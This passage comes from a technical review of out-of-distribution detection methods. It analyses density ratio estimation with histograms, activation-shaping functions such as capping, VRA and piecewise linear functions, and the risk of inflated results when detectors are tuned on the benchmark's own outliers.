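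If a bin contains outliers but no ID samples, the estimated ratio is infinite. This can happen even where ID data do occur, since a bin expected to hold three ID samples will be empty about 5% of the time. If the bin has no outliers either, the ratio is undefined. A common fix is to add a small constant to every count, but the result then depends on the constant. For a bin with ten outliers and no ID samples, and equal totals, adding 0.5 gives a ratio of about 21 and adding 1 gives about 11. The constant can therefore change whether this bin ranks above or below one with a well-measured ratio of 15.

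Chance also affects which bins the detector flags. A bin can have a high estimated ratio just because few ID samples happened to fall in it. A detector that flags the bins with the highest ratios will include some of these, and new ID data will land in them more often than the first sample suggested. The developer should therefore measure the false alarm rate on ID data held out from the histogram.

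Bin-width rules minimise the squared error of a density estimate, and mistakes where the density is low add little to that error. If p_in is 0.001 in some bin and the histogram estimates 0.002, the squared error is tiny, but a ratio with p_in in the denominator comes out at half its true value. A width that suits the density may therefore be too narrow for estimating the ratio in the tails.

A large ID data set makes these problems manageable for a single activation. Five per cent of 1.28 million images is 64,000, enough to fill many bins. But small errors add up when a detector combines many activations. Suppose it sums the log ratios from 2,048 separate histograms, and every relevant bin holds 1,000 ID samples and 1,000 outliers. Each ratio is then accurate to within about 5%. If the errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of about 2.0, so the combined ratio is uncertain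 by a factor of about 7.6. This does little harm if most activations help to separate ID inputs from outliers, because the true log ratios add up too, but it does more harm if only a few activations help.

More elaborate density models have a similar problem. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (Antipov, Palma and colleagues, 2026) uses continuous normalizing flows, which are neural networks that can compute the density of a whole input. Computing two densities separately takes two numerical integrations, and their errors compound in the ratio. The paper's method computes the log ratio directly in a single integration, and it performs competitively on simulated data with known ratios. A classifier like the one Steinwart and colleagues trained also avoids estimating the densities separately. All these methods need samples or a model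 of both distributions, so they can help a developer make better use of the outliers already available, but they don't provide missing ones.

### What one-dimensional histograms miss

Building a separate histogram for each activation avoids the empty cubes. With 20 bins each, 2,048 activations need 40,960 bin counts, while a joint histogram would need 20^2,048. However, separate histograms contain no information about how activations vary together.

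In this example, two activations each lie between 0 and 2. An activation is low if it is below 1 and high otherwise. The table shows how often each combination of low and high occurs, and samples are spread evenly within each combination.

| First activation | Second activation | Share of ID inputs | Share of outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 50% | 0% |
| Low | High | 0% | 50% |
| High | Low | 0% | 50% |
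| High | High | 50% | 0% |

The two activations have a correlation of 0.75 in ID data and −0.75 among outliers, but each one on its own is uniform between 0 and 2 in both groups. So both marginal density ratios are 1 everywhere, and a detector that multiplies them gives every input the same score. Its AUROC is 50% regardless of the number of samples or the width of the bins. A joint histogram with four bins separates ID data from outliers perfectly.

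Histograms of pairs would solve this case but not every similar one. Suppose there are three activations, each either high or low, and that ID inputs always have an even number of high activations while outliers always have an odd number. If all the permitted combinations are equally likely, every pair of activations has the same distribution in both groups, so only a histogram of all three can separate the two groups.

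Real networks are unlikely to produce such exact cancellation, and marginal histograms can still be useful when the marginals differ. Moody and Usevitch (2025), in *Automatic Grid Updates for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks using Layer Histograms*, detect outliers with one histogram per feature and report state-of-the-art results on OpenOOD v1.5, a standard benchmark. VRA, a method for designing shaping functions, also uses marginal histograms of the activations. But the energy score combines all the shaped activations, so it can reflect some joint structure that the histograms did not contain.

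### Ways round the dimension problem

The lower bounds apply to classes of densities that are assumed only to have a certain smoothness. An estimator can do better than these bounds if the developer assumes more about the data, but it can fail if the assumption is wrong.

**Independence.** If all activations are independent, the joint density is the product of the marginals, and the developer only has to estimate one-dimensional densities. A less restrictive forest model links some pairs of activations without forming loops, and builds the joint density from the marginals and the densities of the linked pairs. For 2,048 activations it needs at most 2,047 pairs, and the histogram rate for each pair is n^(−1/2), or about 0.0009 with 1.28 million images. A forest would solve the example with two activations but fail on the one with three, where no pair contains useful information. More data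 will not remove the error that such dependence causes.

*Beyond Smoothness* (Vandermeulen and Ledent, 2022) assumes that the density has **low rank**, meaning that it is a weighted sum of k densities, each a product of one-dimensional densities. The ID data in the two-activation example have this form with k = 2, since one component covers the cases where both activations are low and the other covers those where both are high. With ten activations, 20 bins each and k = 5, a low-rank histogram has 1,000 bin heights and five weights, while an ordinary joint histogram has about ten trillion bins.

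If the one-dimensional components have bounded slopes, an estimator of this kind reaches an L1 error of about n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, in any number of dimensions. On the same densities, an ordinary histogram can converge more slowly than n^(−1/d). With 1.28 million images and 2,048 dimensions, n^(−1/3) is about 0.009 and n^(−1/d) is about 0.993. Even if the density only roughly fits the model, the estimator's error for large samples is at most about three times that of the best low-rank histogram with the same k and number of bins.

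Vandermeulen and Ledent prove their results for estimators that search too many candidate histograms to run in practice. In their experiments, they instead used an existing algorithm for factorising tables of non-negative numbers. It consistently beat the ordinary histogram, but the proofs do not cover it. The number of components can also become unmanageable. With d activations, a density that depends on whether the number of high activations is even or odd can need 2^(d−1) components.

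**Low-dimensional support.** Activations may lie on or near a curve or surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space. An ordinary density can't describe data that lie exactly on such a set. If all ID data lie on a circle in the plane, for example, the density is infinite on the circle and zero elsewhere. *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (Kendrick, 2025) proves that a kernel estimate can still converge if it measures density along the set, for a broad class of sets that includes surfaces with corners. On smooth surfaces, the error follows the usual kernel rate with the surface's lower dimension in the exponent. If the same is true for the activations, a ten-dimensional surface gives a rate of 0.018 for 1.28 million images, compared with 0.973 for the full 2,048 dimensions.

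This helps less with outliers, which may not lie on the same surface. A density measured along the ID surface is undefined for inputs off it. The detector then needs a limit on how far from the surface an input may lie, and setting that limit requires an assumption like the minimum distance τ between outliers and ID data that made detection learnable.

The rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) improves as the density's smoothness, β, grows. To match the n^(−2/3) of a one-dimensional histogram, β must equal d, so a density over 2,048 activations would need about 2,048 well-behaved derivatives, and no realistic sample could confirm that it has them. Kernels that exploit more than two derivatives must take negative values in places, so the estimated density can be negative, and a ratio of such estimates is meaningless.

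A developer can also fix the bandwidth h, which sets the width of the bumps in a kernel estimate, and estimate a blurred version of the density. The Carnegie Mellon University notes on density estimation recommend this in high dimensions, where they describe precise estimation as hopeless. For a fixed h, the largest error in estimating the blurred density shrinks as √(log n / n) in any dimension. But the guarantee behind this rate depends on nh^d, and for h = 0.5 and d = 2,048, h^d is about 10^(−617). A much larger h avoids this tiny factor but may blur ID data and outliers together.

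A histogram of a single score computed from all the activations, such as the energy score, converges at the one-dimensional rate. But the score may discard the difference between in-distribution data and outliers, as in Zhang and colleagues' construction.

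## Experiments that build the histogram from the test outliers

Sun and colleagues widened the difference between the average activations of ID data and outliers by capping every activation at a fixed value. In 2023, Xu, Lian and colleagues asked in *VRA* (Variational Rectified Activation) whether another shaping function would widen it more. "Variational" refers to the calculus of variations, a method for finding the best function. To compute that function, which depends on the density ratio, they built histograms of p_out from the benchmark's own outliers.

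### The objective and its solution

Let z be the activation of one unit and g(z) its value after shaping. Call the mean of g(z) over ID data minus its mean over outliers the gap:

E_in[g(z)] − E_out[g(z)].

The gap alone can't single out a function. Doubling any function with a positive gap doubles the gap but leaves the ranking of inputs exactly as it was, so there is always a "better" function. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changing ID activations, and minimise

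E_in[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ(E_in[g(z)] − E_out[g(z)]).

The developer chooses λ, a positive number that sets how much change to accept in return for a wider gap.

The value of g at one activation has no effect on the terms for any other activation, so we can minimise the objective separately at each z. There it contributes

(g − z)² p_in(z) − 2λg(p_in(z) − p_out(z)).

This is a quadratic in g, and its slope is 2(g − z)p_in(z) − 2λ(p_in(z) − p_out(z)). Setting the slope to zero and dividing by 2p_in(z) gives the best function:

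g*(z) = z + λ(1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z)).

The correction to z depends only on the density ratio. When the ratio is 1, the activation doesn't change. g* raises the activation by at most λ where outliers are rarer than ID data, but can lower it by any amount where they are more common.

If outliers occur at an activation that ID data never produce, no best function exists. The penalty is an average over ID data, so lowering g at that activation widens the gap without limit and leaves the penalty unchanged. With histograms, this happens whenever a bin contains outliers but no ID samples.

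Suppose, then, that ID data occur wherever outliers do. The average of the density ratio over ID data is the integral of p_in × p_out/p_in, which is the integral of p_out, or 1. The average correction over ID data is therefore zero, and g* leaves the ID mean unchanged. Over outliers, the average of the ratio is 1 + χ², where

χ² = ∫ p_out(z)²/p_in(z) dz − 1

is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much two densities differ that is zero only when they are the same. The outlier mean falls by λχ², so the gap grows by λχ². The paper itself proves only that the gap grows by at least E_in[(g*(z) − z)²]/(2λ), which works out at λχ²/2, half the true increase.

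### An example with three activations

Suppose a unit outputs only the values 0.2, 1.0 and 2.5, and λ is 0.5.

| Activation | Share of ID inputs | Share of outliers | Density ratio | g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 60% | 2 | −0.30 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 2.5 | 10% | 20% | 2 | 2.00 |

Before shaping, the mean is 0.91 for ID data and 0.82 for outliers, a gap of 0.09. After shaping, the ID mean is still 0.91 but the outlier mean is about 0.49, so the gap is about 0.42. This increase of 0.33 in the gap equals λ times the chi-squared divergence, which is 0.67.

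These classifiers never produce negative activations in this layer, so a developer may prefer to replace −0.30 with 0. The ID mean is then 1.00, the outlier mean is 0.67 and the gap is 0.33, so this change removes about a quarter of the increase.

A wider gap does not by itself improve detection. A detector that uses this one activation as its score has an AUROC of 60% both before and after shaping (counting ties as half), because g* keeps the three values in the same order. The order changes only when λ exceeds 0.9. The middle value then becomes the highest, and AUROC rises to 70%, the best possible with these shares. For very large λ, the correction is much larger than the original activation, so ranking inputs by g* amounts to ranking them by the density ratio.

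The gap matters more when a detector sums many activations, because differences in the means accumulate faster than random variation does. For the sum of 100 independent activations like this one, the same shaping with λ = 0.5 raises AUROC from about 79% to above 99.9%.

However, a network's class scores are weighted sums, and some weights are negative, so raising an activation can lower a class score. Xu and colleagues respond with an inequality showing that the energy score is at most a constant plus a multiple of the overall size of the activations. This is a weak argument, because widening the gap between two upper bounds need not widen the gap between the scores themselves. The case for using g* with the energy score therefore depends on the experiments.

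### From histograms to two cutoffs

To see what g* looks like in a real network, Xu and colleagues built histograms of the activations of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They did this for ImageNet and for three sets of outliers, drawn from iNaturalist (photographs of living species), SUN and Places (both collections of scenes). For all three, g* lowered both low and high activations and raised those in between, as in the three-value example, whereas capping affects only the high ones. The same pattern appeared in a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

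A deployed detector can't compute g*, so VRA imitates its shape with a simpler function:

- activations below a lower cutoff α become 0;
- activations between α and an upper cutoff β stay the same;
- activations above β become β.

Each unit gets its own cutoffs, which are quantiles of its activations on ID data. The function therefore requires no outliers, but the developer still has to choose the quantiles, which Xu and colleagues tuned on images of random noise. On CIFAR-10 they used the 60th and 95th percentiles. The lower cutoff sets more than half of a unit's ID activations to zero, although the paper describes the activations it suppresses as abnormally low. Using the same two cutoffs for every unit was slightly worse on CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 19.44% instead of 17.74%.

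A variant called VRA+ also adds a constant to the activations between the cutoffs. In the three-value example, capping activations at 1.5 widens the gap from 0.09 to 0.19. Setting the lowest value to zero as well widens it to 0.25, and adding 0.3 to the middle value raises it to 0.37, not far from the 0.42 that g* achieves.

The exact shape seems to matter fairly little in real networks. On CIFAR-10, a crude version that set every activation to either 0 or a single fixed value reached an FPR95 of 20.37% at the best of four thresholds, compared with 26.55% for the energy score without shaping. Multiplying the middle activations by 1.5 instead of leaving them unchanged lowered VRA's FPR95 from 17.74% to 16.81%.

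Although VRA uses no outliers when it runs, its inventors settled on its shape after looking at histograms of outliers from the benchmark. iNaturalist, SUN and Places are three of the four outlier sets in the ImageNet test. If this had inflated the results much, VRA's advantage over capping should be greatest on those three. FPR95 shows no such pattern:

| Outlier set | In the published histograms? | Capping | VRA |
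|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Yes | 20.38% | 15.70% |
| SUN | Yes | 24.20% | 26.94% |
| Places | Yes | 33.85% | 37.85% |
| Textures | No | 47.30% | 21.47% |

The largest improvement by far was on Textures, and VRA was slightly worse than capping on SUN and Places. A function with two cutoffs per unit, both taken from ID data, also has little capacity to memorise particular outliers.

The results of these comparisons can depend on which function the software applies. A third-party version, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.vra*, also takes each unit's cutoffs from ID data, but it raises low activations to the lower cutoff instead of setting them to zero. Its default cutoffs are the 1st and 99th percentiles. If a unit outputs exactly 0 for more than 1% of ID inputs, as many units do, its lower cutoff is 0 and has no effect. With these defaults, pytorch-ood mostly caps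 high activations, so testing it gives little evidence about the value of suppressing low ones.

### The upper-bound test

Xu and colleagues then tested how much they could gain by imitating g* more closely. They applied two versions of g* itself, both computed from histograms. The first assumes that all ID data and outliers are known in advance, which makes p_out a full oracle histogram. The second uses a random 1% of the ID data and 1% of the outliers. The results below are averages over six outlier sets for each CIFAR collection and four for ImageNet.

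| ID data | Measure | Energy score | VRA | Histograms from 1% of the data | Histograms from all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 26.55% | 17.74% | 13.27% | 0.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 94.57% | 96.47% | 97.75% | 99.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 68.45% | 47.12% | 23.62% | 1.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 81.19% | 90.21% | 94.20% | 99.69% |
| ImageNet | FPR95 | 58.41% | 25.49% | 13.09% | 3.50% |
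| ImageNet | AUROC | 86.17% | 94.57% | 96.89% | 99.31% |

The paper calls both histogram versions near-perfect. That is fair for the last column, but with histograms built from 1% of the data, the CIFAR-100 detector still accepted almost a quarter of the outliers.

The table's CIFAR-100 figure for VRA, 47.12%, is not comparable with the energy score beside it. Elsewhere in the paper, 47.12% is the result for VRA combined with ODIN, an older detector that rescales the class scores and slightly alters each image before computing softmax confidence. VRA combined with the energy score reached 53.24%, so VRA itself contributes less on CIFAR-100 than it appears to in the table.

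The "upper bound" test also isn't a strict upper bound, because a detector with full knowledge of p_out could in principle do better than the last column. The function g* treats each activation separately, so it can't use differences in how activations vary together. It would change nothing in the earlier example, where two activations differed between ID data and outliers only in their correlation. Even for independent activations, the best detector multiplies the density ratios, whereas g* puts them into weighted sums.

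### How much of the gain is fitting to the sample

A more serious problem in the other direction is that histograms built from all the data include the inputs that the detector then scores. Each outlier adds one to the outlier count in its own bin, which raises the density ratio there and makes that outlier look more suspicious. Each ID input lowers the ratio in its own bin and so looks less suspicious.

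In a preprint also called *VRA*, Xu and Lian (2023) ran a first version of the test on CIFAR-10 alone, with 100 bins and λ = 5. They warned that the result "may not be so reliable" because they built the histograms from the outliers used for evaluation. They reported an average FPR95 of 0.17%, which does not match their figures for the individual outlier sets. The conference paper added CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and reported an average of 0.96% for CIFAR-10. It does not repeat the warning, give the bin count or λ, or indicate that held-out data were used for this test.

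A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that ID data and outliers follow exactly the same distribution, so that no detector can beat an AUROC of 50% on new inputs. Draw 10,000 samples of each and sort them into 100 equally likely bins. The two histograms will differ by chance, and the chi-squared divergence between them will be about

2 × 100/10,000 = 0.02

instead of zero. The gap grows by λ times this divergence, so g* creates a gap of 0.02λ between two samples that have no real difference. For a single activation this hardly matters, because the corrections have a standard deviation of √0.02 λ, or about 0.14λ, seven times the gap.

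Xu and Lian report that the DenseNet has 342 units in its penultimate layer. If the activations are independent and each has its own histogram, the gaps add up to 6.8λ, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to 2.6λ. A detector that adds up the corrections would reach an AUROC of about 97% on the samples used to build the histograms and 50% on any others. With the 2,048 units of ResNet-50 and the same numbers of bins and samples, the AUROC on the samples used to build the histograms would be practically 100%.

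The inflation in the real test must be smaller than this. Real activations are correlated, so 342 units give far fewer than 342 independent chances to fit noise, and the class scores weight the units unequally and sometimes negatively. The number of histograms matters even more. If all 342 units shared one histogram, there would be 100 bins to fit instead of 34,200, and the same calculation would give an AUROC of about 54%. Xu and colleagues derive g* for one unit at a time and set VRA's cutoffs unit by unit, which suggests that the upper-bound test also used separate histograms, but they do not confirm this.

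The results from 1% of the data are more trustworthy. If the detector scored the full test sets, about 99% of the inputs weren't used to build the histograms, so self-counting can explain very little. The ImageNet outlier sets contain 10,000 images each, except Textures with 5,640, so 1% is 100 images, or 56 for Textures. With 100 bins, that would be about one outlier per bin or fewer. Even with such rough histograms, the detectors beat VRA on all three ID data sets.

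Using all the data instead of 1% lowered FPR95 by another 12.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 22.0 on CIFAR-100 and 9.6 on ImageNet. Some of this is a real benefit of more accurate histograms and some is probably fitting to the sample, but readers cannot separate the two using the published figures. Building the histograms from a random half of each data set and scoring the other half would help separate them. Until someone reports that result, the full-data FPR95 values of 0.96%, 1.58% and 3.50% are best read as optimistic limits for this method.

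### What the outlier samples were worth

The 1% results give a more cautious estimate of the value of knowing p_out. The 1% histograms lowered FPR95 by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 on ImageNet compared with VRA, and by 29.6 points on CIFAR-100 compared with the energy-score version of VRA. So the outlier samples helped most where VRA was weakest. Without these samples, VRA had already achieved 66% of the reduction from the plain energy score to the 1% histograms on CIFAR-10, and 73% on ImageNet.

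Combining the activations better can recover some of the rest. Since g* widens the gap in the activations themselves, Xu and colleagues added the sum of the shaped activations directly to the energy score. They also replaced the two cutoffs with a quadratic function that is likewise low at both ends and high in the middle. This variant, VRA++, had an FPR95 of 15.52% on CIFAR-10, 35.20% on CIFAR-100 and 18.63% on ImageNet, without an outlier histogram. The CIFAR-10 result is within about two points of the detector that used 1% of the outliers. Part of the apparent benefit of knowing p_out therefore came from making up for an imperfect score.

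Even histograms built from 1% of the data separated most outliers from ID data, so the networks' activations must contain much of the information that a detector needs, unlike in the earlier case of the dogs and cats. This may be partly due to the choice of outliers, because those in the ImageNet benchmark come from categories that do not overlap with ImageNet's. For outliers that resemble the training classes more closely, the activations could contain much less information for g* to use.

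None of these figures, including the 1% results, estimates how well a detector would perform in use. Holding out 99% of the outliers ensures that no image is used both to build the histogram and to test the detector, but the test images still come from the same collections. A developer with 100 representative samples of every future kind of outlier would no longer be dealing with an unknown source. The averages may also combine results from several detectors. If each outlier set had its own histogram, each result comes from a function built for one kind of outlier, whereas a deployed detector must use a single function for all inputs.

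The formula for g* shows what happens when the outliers change. Suppose a developer computes g* from one outlier density, p_out, and the outliers in use follow another, q. Shaping then changes the gap for the new outliers by

λ(E_q[p_out(z)/p_in(z)] − 1),

where E_q is the average over the new outliers. The change is positive only if they tend to fall where the old ones were more common than ID data. In the three-value example, suppose 30% of the new outliers have an activation of 0.2, 70% have an activation of 1.0 and none have 2.5. Their average density ratio, using the old histogram, is 0.83. Without shaping, the gap between ID data and these outliers is 0.15. The function that raised the gap for the original outliers from 0.09 to 0.42 lowers this one to 0.07.

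## Numerical studies that assume a shape for the outlier density

A researcher with no outlier samples can still assume a formula for p_out and work out which shaping function suits it. The result and any conclusions about real outliers depend on that formula.

### The model behind clipping

Sun and colleagues used formulas of this kind to explain why capping activations helps. They model an ID activation with a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Because outliers produce unusually high activations in a few units, they model an outlier activation with an epsilon-skew-normal distribution. In both cases, they replace negative values with 0. The epsilon-skew-normal distribution joins halves of two different bell curves at μ. The lower half has width (1 + ε)σ and the upper half (1 − ε)σ, so a negative ε gives a long upper tail.

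A cap at c lowers each activation by its excess above c, if it has any. It therefore widens the gap between the ID and outlier means whenever outliers have the larger average excess. In the skewed model with c above μ, the average excess is

(1 − ε)²σ φ(u) − (1 − ε)(c − μ)(1 − Φ(u)), where u = (c − μ)/((1 − ε)σ),

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Setting ε to 0 gives the formula for ID data. The excess grows with σ and with positive skew, so capping widens the gap if outliers are more variable than ID data, more positively skewed, or both.

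Sun and colleagues plot this for μ = 0.5 and c = 1. If σ is 0.5 for ID data, the cap lowers the ID mean by 0.042. It lowers the outlier mean by 0.137 if outliers have the same σ and ε = −0.4, and by 0.198 if they have no skew and a σ of 1. If outliers had no skew and a σ of 0.3, the cap would lower their mean by only 0.006, which would narrow the gap between the ID and outlier means.

The assumption of skew has some support from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the units' average activations were positively skewed for all four sets of benchmark outliers. Sun and colleagues trace this partly to batch normalization, which rescales activations using means and variances recorded from ID data. When they recomputed those statistics on a batch of outliers, the unusual pattern disappeared. Networks with two other kinds of normalization also had erratic outlier activations, so batch normalization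 can't be the only cause.

The model is less helpful for choosing the cap. In the skewed example, the ID mean is 0.54 and the outlier mean is 0.82, so the gap is −0.28. A cap at 1 raises the gap to −0.19, and lower caps raise it further towards zero, so by this measure the lowest cap would be best. But on ImageNet, a cap of 1.00 gave the best FPR95, 31.43%. A cap of 0.50 gave 74.62%, worse than the 58.41% without any cap. Accuracy on ID images also fell, from 75.08% to 67.14%, so a low cap probably removes differences between activations that the class scores depend on.

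### Random features and the information bottleneck

Sun and colleagues chose a shaping function and asked which outliers it suits. In *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi (2025) instead assume a p_out and compute a function from it. For an activation z, their shaped activation z̃ is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean g(z) and standard deviation s(z). The mean g(z) corresponds to an ordinary shaping function.

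They choose g and s to minimise

L = −D + α[I(Z; Z̃) − βI(Z̃; Y)].

D is the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the distributions of z̃ are for ID data and outliers. The KL divergence from p to q is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, and D adds the divergences in both directions. I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and Y records whether the input is an outlier. The bracket, called the information bottleneck, penalises z̃ for keeping details of the activation but rewards it for keeping information about Y. The weight α scales the whole bracket, and β scales the reward.

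An example based on the paper's appendix shows why D needs a penalty. Suppose ID and outlier activations are both normal with standard deviation 1, their means differ by 1, and z̃ is Wz plus noise with standard deviation 1. With β = 1, the two parts of the loss are

D = W²/(1 + W²) and bottleneck = ½ log(1 + W²).

Raising W from 3 to 10 increases D only from 0.90 to 0.99 but doubles the bottleneck term from 1.15 to 2.31. A larger W would always be better without the penalty, which makes the best W² equal to 2/α − 1. The best W is therefore 1.73 for α = 0.5, 1 for α = 1, and zero for α = 2, where z̃ does not depend on the activation.

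Mondal and colleagues report that the noise s(z) never vanished in their simulations, and infer that random features appear to be better than deterministic ones. But the penalty makes nonzero noise almost inevitable, because I(Z; Z̃) grows without limit as the noise shrinks where g varies smoothly.

To avoid working in 2,048 dimensions, they assume that activations are independent of one another within ID data and within outliers, and that each shaped activation depends only on its own z. They then solve a separate problem for each unit. The divergence D splits into a sum over units, but mutual information generally does not, contrary to the derivation in their appendix. Y is a yes-or-no variable, so the units together can carry at most one bit of information about it, but adding up 0.01 bits from each of 2,048 units would give about 20 bits. The errors cancel if β is 1, but the main simulations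 use β = 10. The one-unit solutions are therefore only approximate solutions to the original problem, even if the activations are independent.

No formula gives the best g, so the computation uses gradient descent on a grid of activations:

1. Start with g(z) = z and the same noise at every grid point.
2. Compute the density of z̃ for ID data and for outliers. Each is a mixture of bell curves, one per grid point, weighted by p_in or p_out.
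3. Calculate how the loss would change with g and s at each grid point, and move both slightly in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat until they settle.

This takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. The loss can have several local minima, so the answer may depend on the starting point. The starting point also affects the sign of g, because reversing the sign of every z̃ leaves D and both mutual-information terms unchanged, so g and −g have the same loss. Their energy scores, however, would be very different. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not yet cover the score.

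### Gaussian, Laplace and inverse Gaussian outliers

Mondal and colleagues ran the computation for three outlier densities, each time with Gaussian (normal) ID activations. The Laplace density falls off exponentially on both sides of its centre, so it has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

The inverse Gaussian is a distribution over positive numbers. Here it models an activation's distance from the in-distribution (ID) mean, measured in ID standard deviations, so that most of the assumed outliers fall where ID data are rare. It requires no outlier samples and is proposed for cases where nothing is known about the outliers.

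| Outlier density | ID mean and standard deviation | Outlier parameters | Shape of g for positive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −0.5 and 0.5 | Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | Rises, then falls |
| Laplace | 0 and 0.66 | Centre 0, scale 1 | Zero, then a jump and a rise, then flatter |
| Inverse Gaussian | 0 and 0.66 | Mean distance 3.3, shape 15 | Zero, then rises, then falls |

A larger α flattens g at high activations in all three cases, which makes g resemble a cap. With Laplace outliers, a larger α also widens the range of low activations that g sets to zero.

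In a separate experiment, Mondal and colleagues added five levels of noise to ImageNet photographs, treated the noisy images as outliers for a ResNet-50 and tuned a shaping function for each level. Noisier images led to functions with a lower bottleneck term, which corresponds to a larger α. They estimated that term by assuming that the outliers follow a Laplace distribution, so the experiment does not test that assumption.

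The density ratios implied by the three sets of parameters are very different:

| Activation | Gaussian | Laplace | Inverse Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 55 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2,981 | 11 | 36 |

The computation sets low activations to zero with both Laplace and inverse Gaussian outliers, although they are much stronger evidence in the inverse Gaussian case. With Laplace outliers, the ratio stays between 0.67 and 0.83 for all activations from 0 to 0.87, so low activations are weak evidence of whether an input is an outlier, and merging them loses little. With inverse Gaussian outliers, an activation near zero almost certainly comes from ID data.

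In the Gaussian case, the density ratio is e^(4z), so a higher activation is always stronger evidence of an outlier, but the falling part of g gives some very high activations the same value as moderate ones. The noise s(z) also varies with z and may preserve the distinction, but the detectors that Mondal and colleagues tested use only g.

They attribute the zeroing of low activations to heavy tails, but their simulations can't establish this because the position of the outliers changed along with the tails. The Laplace and inverse Gaussian densities are centred on the ID mean, while the Gaussian is shifted by two standard deviations. A run with a wide Gaussian centred on the ID mean would help separate the two explanations.

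### Do existing detectors assume an outlier density?

Mondal and colleagues suggest that existing shaping functions implicitly make assumptions about p_out. On this reading, capping assumes Gaussian outliers with a large α, and FS-OPT, a function that falls at high activations, assumes Gaussian outliers with a small α. VRA and ASH, which set low activations to zero (ASH may also rescale the rest), would assume outliers with heavier tails. If this were right, a developer could predict which method will work on a given kind of outlier.

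Several outlier densities lead to the same shape, so a matching shape is weak evidence for assuming any one of them. All three formulas produce a flat top when α is large, so a cap does not show that the outliers are Gaussian. Sun and colleagues' analysis of capping assumed outliers that were more skewed or more variable than ID data, but the outliers in the Gaussian simulation are neither.

The assumption about outlier density that a function seems to imply also depends on the objective. Xu and colleagues' best function, g*, lowers an activation only where the density ratio is above 1. For the Laplace density in the table, the ratio is below 1 at low activations, so g* would raise them, whereas VRA sets them to zero. If the Laplace density were narrower, with a scale below about 0.83, the ratio at zero would be above 1 and g* would lower activations near zero. The scale can therefore matter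 as much as the choice between Gaussian and Laplace.

Some methods may depend more on the network than on the outliers. *CORE* (2026) reports that ASH falls to near-chance AUROC on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and attributes this to ASH's need for sparse activations, which transformers do not produce. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) offers another explanation for the inconsistent results of ASH and SCALE, another method that rescales activations. Both rely on an assumption about the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation of the penultimate activations, and real activations often violate it. They also divide one sum of activations by another, which breaks down if a network allows negative activations. Neither paper's explanation requires a particular formula for p_out.

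Measured activations give the reading only partial support. In an appendix, Mondal and colleagues plot the activations of four ImageNet classifiers for ID data and benchmark outliers, and describe their positive parts as follows:

| Network | ID activations | Outlier activations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian | Laplace |
| ViT-B-16 | Gaussian | Gaussian with a different variance |
| MobileNet-v2 | Laplace | Laplace |
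| ViT-L-16 | Gaussian with many zeros | Gaussian with many zeros |

These descriptions are based on how the plots look. Mondal and colleagues say the first two networks match their assumptions and treat the last two as exceptions. Even ViT-B-16 is a loose match, because the Gaussian simulation gave ID data and outliers the same variance and different means.

ResNet-50 fits the Laplace case well, and a cap nearly halved FPR95 on that network. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that capping relies on a Gaussian assumption, because capping worked well where that assumption appears to be false.

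### A piecewise linear function for all three cases

Since a developer does not know which density applies, Mondal and colleagues propose a family of functions flexible enough to approximate the results for all three. The piecewise linear function, or PLF, has three straight segments:

- for 0 ≤ z < z₁, g(z) = y₀ + (y₁ₐ − y₀)z/z₁;
- for z₁ ≤ z < z₂, g(z) = y₁ᵦ + m₁(z − z₁);
- for z ≥ z₂, g(z) = y₁ᵦ + m₁(z₂ − z₁) + m₂(z − z₂).

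Its seven parameters are the two breakpoints z₁ and z₂, the starting height y₀, the height y₁ₐ just before z₁, the height y₁ᵦ at z₁, and the slopes m₁ and m₂. The function can jump at z₁ but not at z₂. A cap at z₂ is the special case where g(z) = z up to z₂ and m₂ = 0. Setting the first segment to zero as well gives VRA.

For ResNet-50, the tuned PLF sets activations below 0.52 to zero. Its output jumps to 0.73 at 0.52, rises to 1.14 at an activation of 1.2, and then falls by 0.3 per unit. It maps an activation of 1 to 1.02 and an activation of 3 to 0.60.

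Mondal and colleagues chose all of these numbers by searching for the lowest FPR95 on ID images and images of random noise, not by deriving them from an assumed outlier density. For the CIFAR collections, they tuned on a sample of iSUN, which is also one of the test outlier sets. A 2026 extended version of the paper places the breakpoints at percentiles of the ID activations and searches for the highest AUROC instead.

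The assumed densities therefore influence only the choice of family, which also contains functions that none of the three simulations produced. For the small MLP-Mixer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the tuned slopes are 0.1 in the middle segment and about 1.8 and 2.0 in the last. These functions amplify the highest activations, whereas a cap would suppress them. PLF also performed well on the two ImageNet networks whose activations fitted none of the cases. Mondal and colleagues take this as a sign that PLF is robust, but it also means that good performance does not confirm the assumptions behind PLF.

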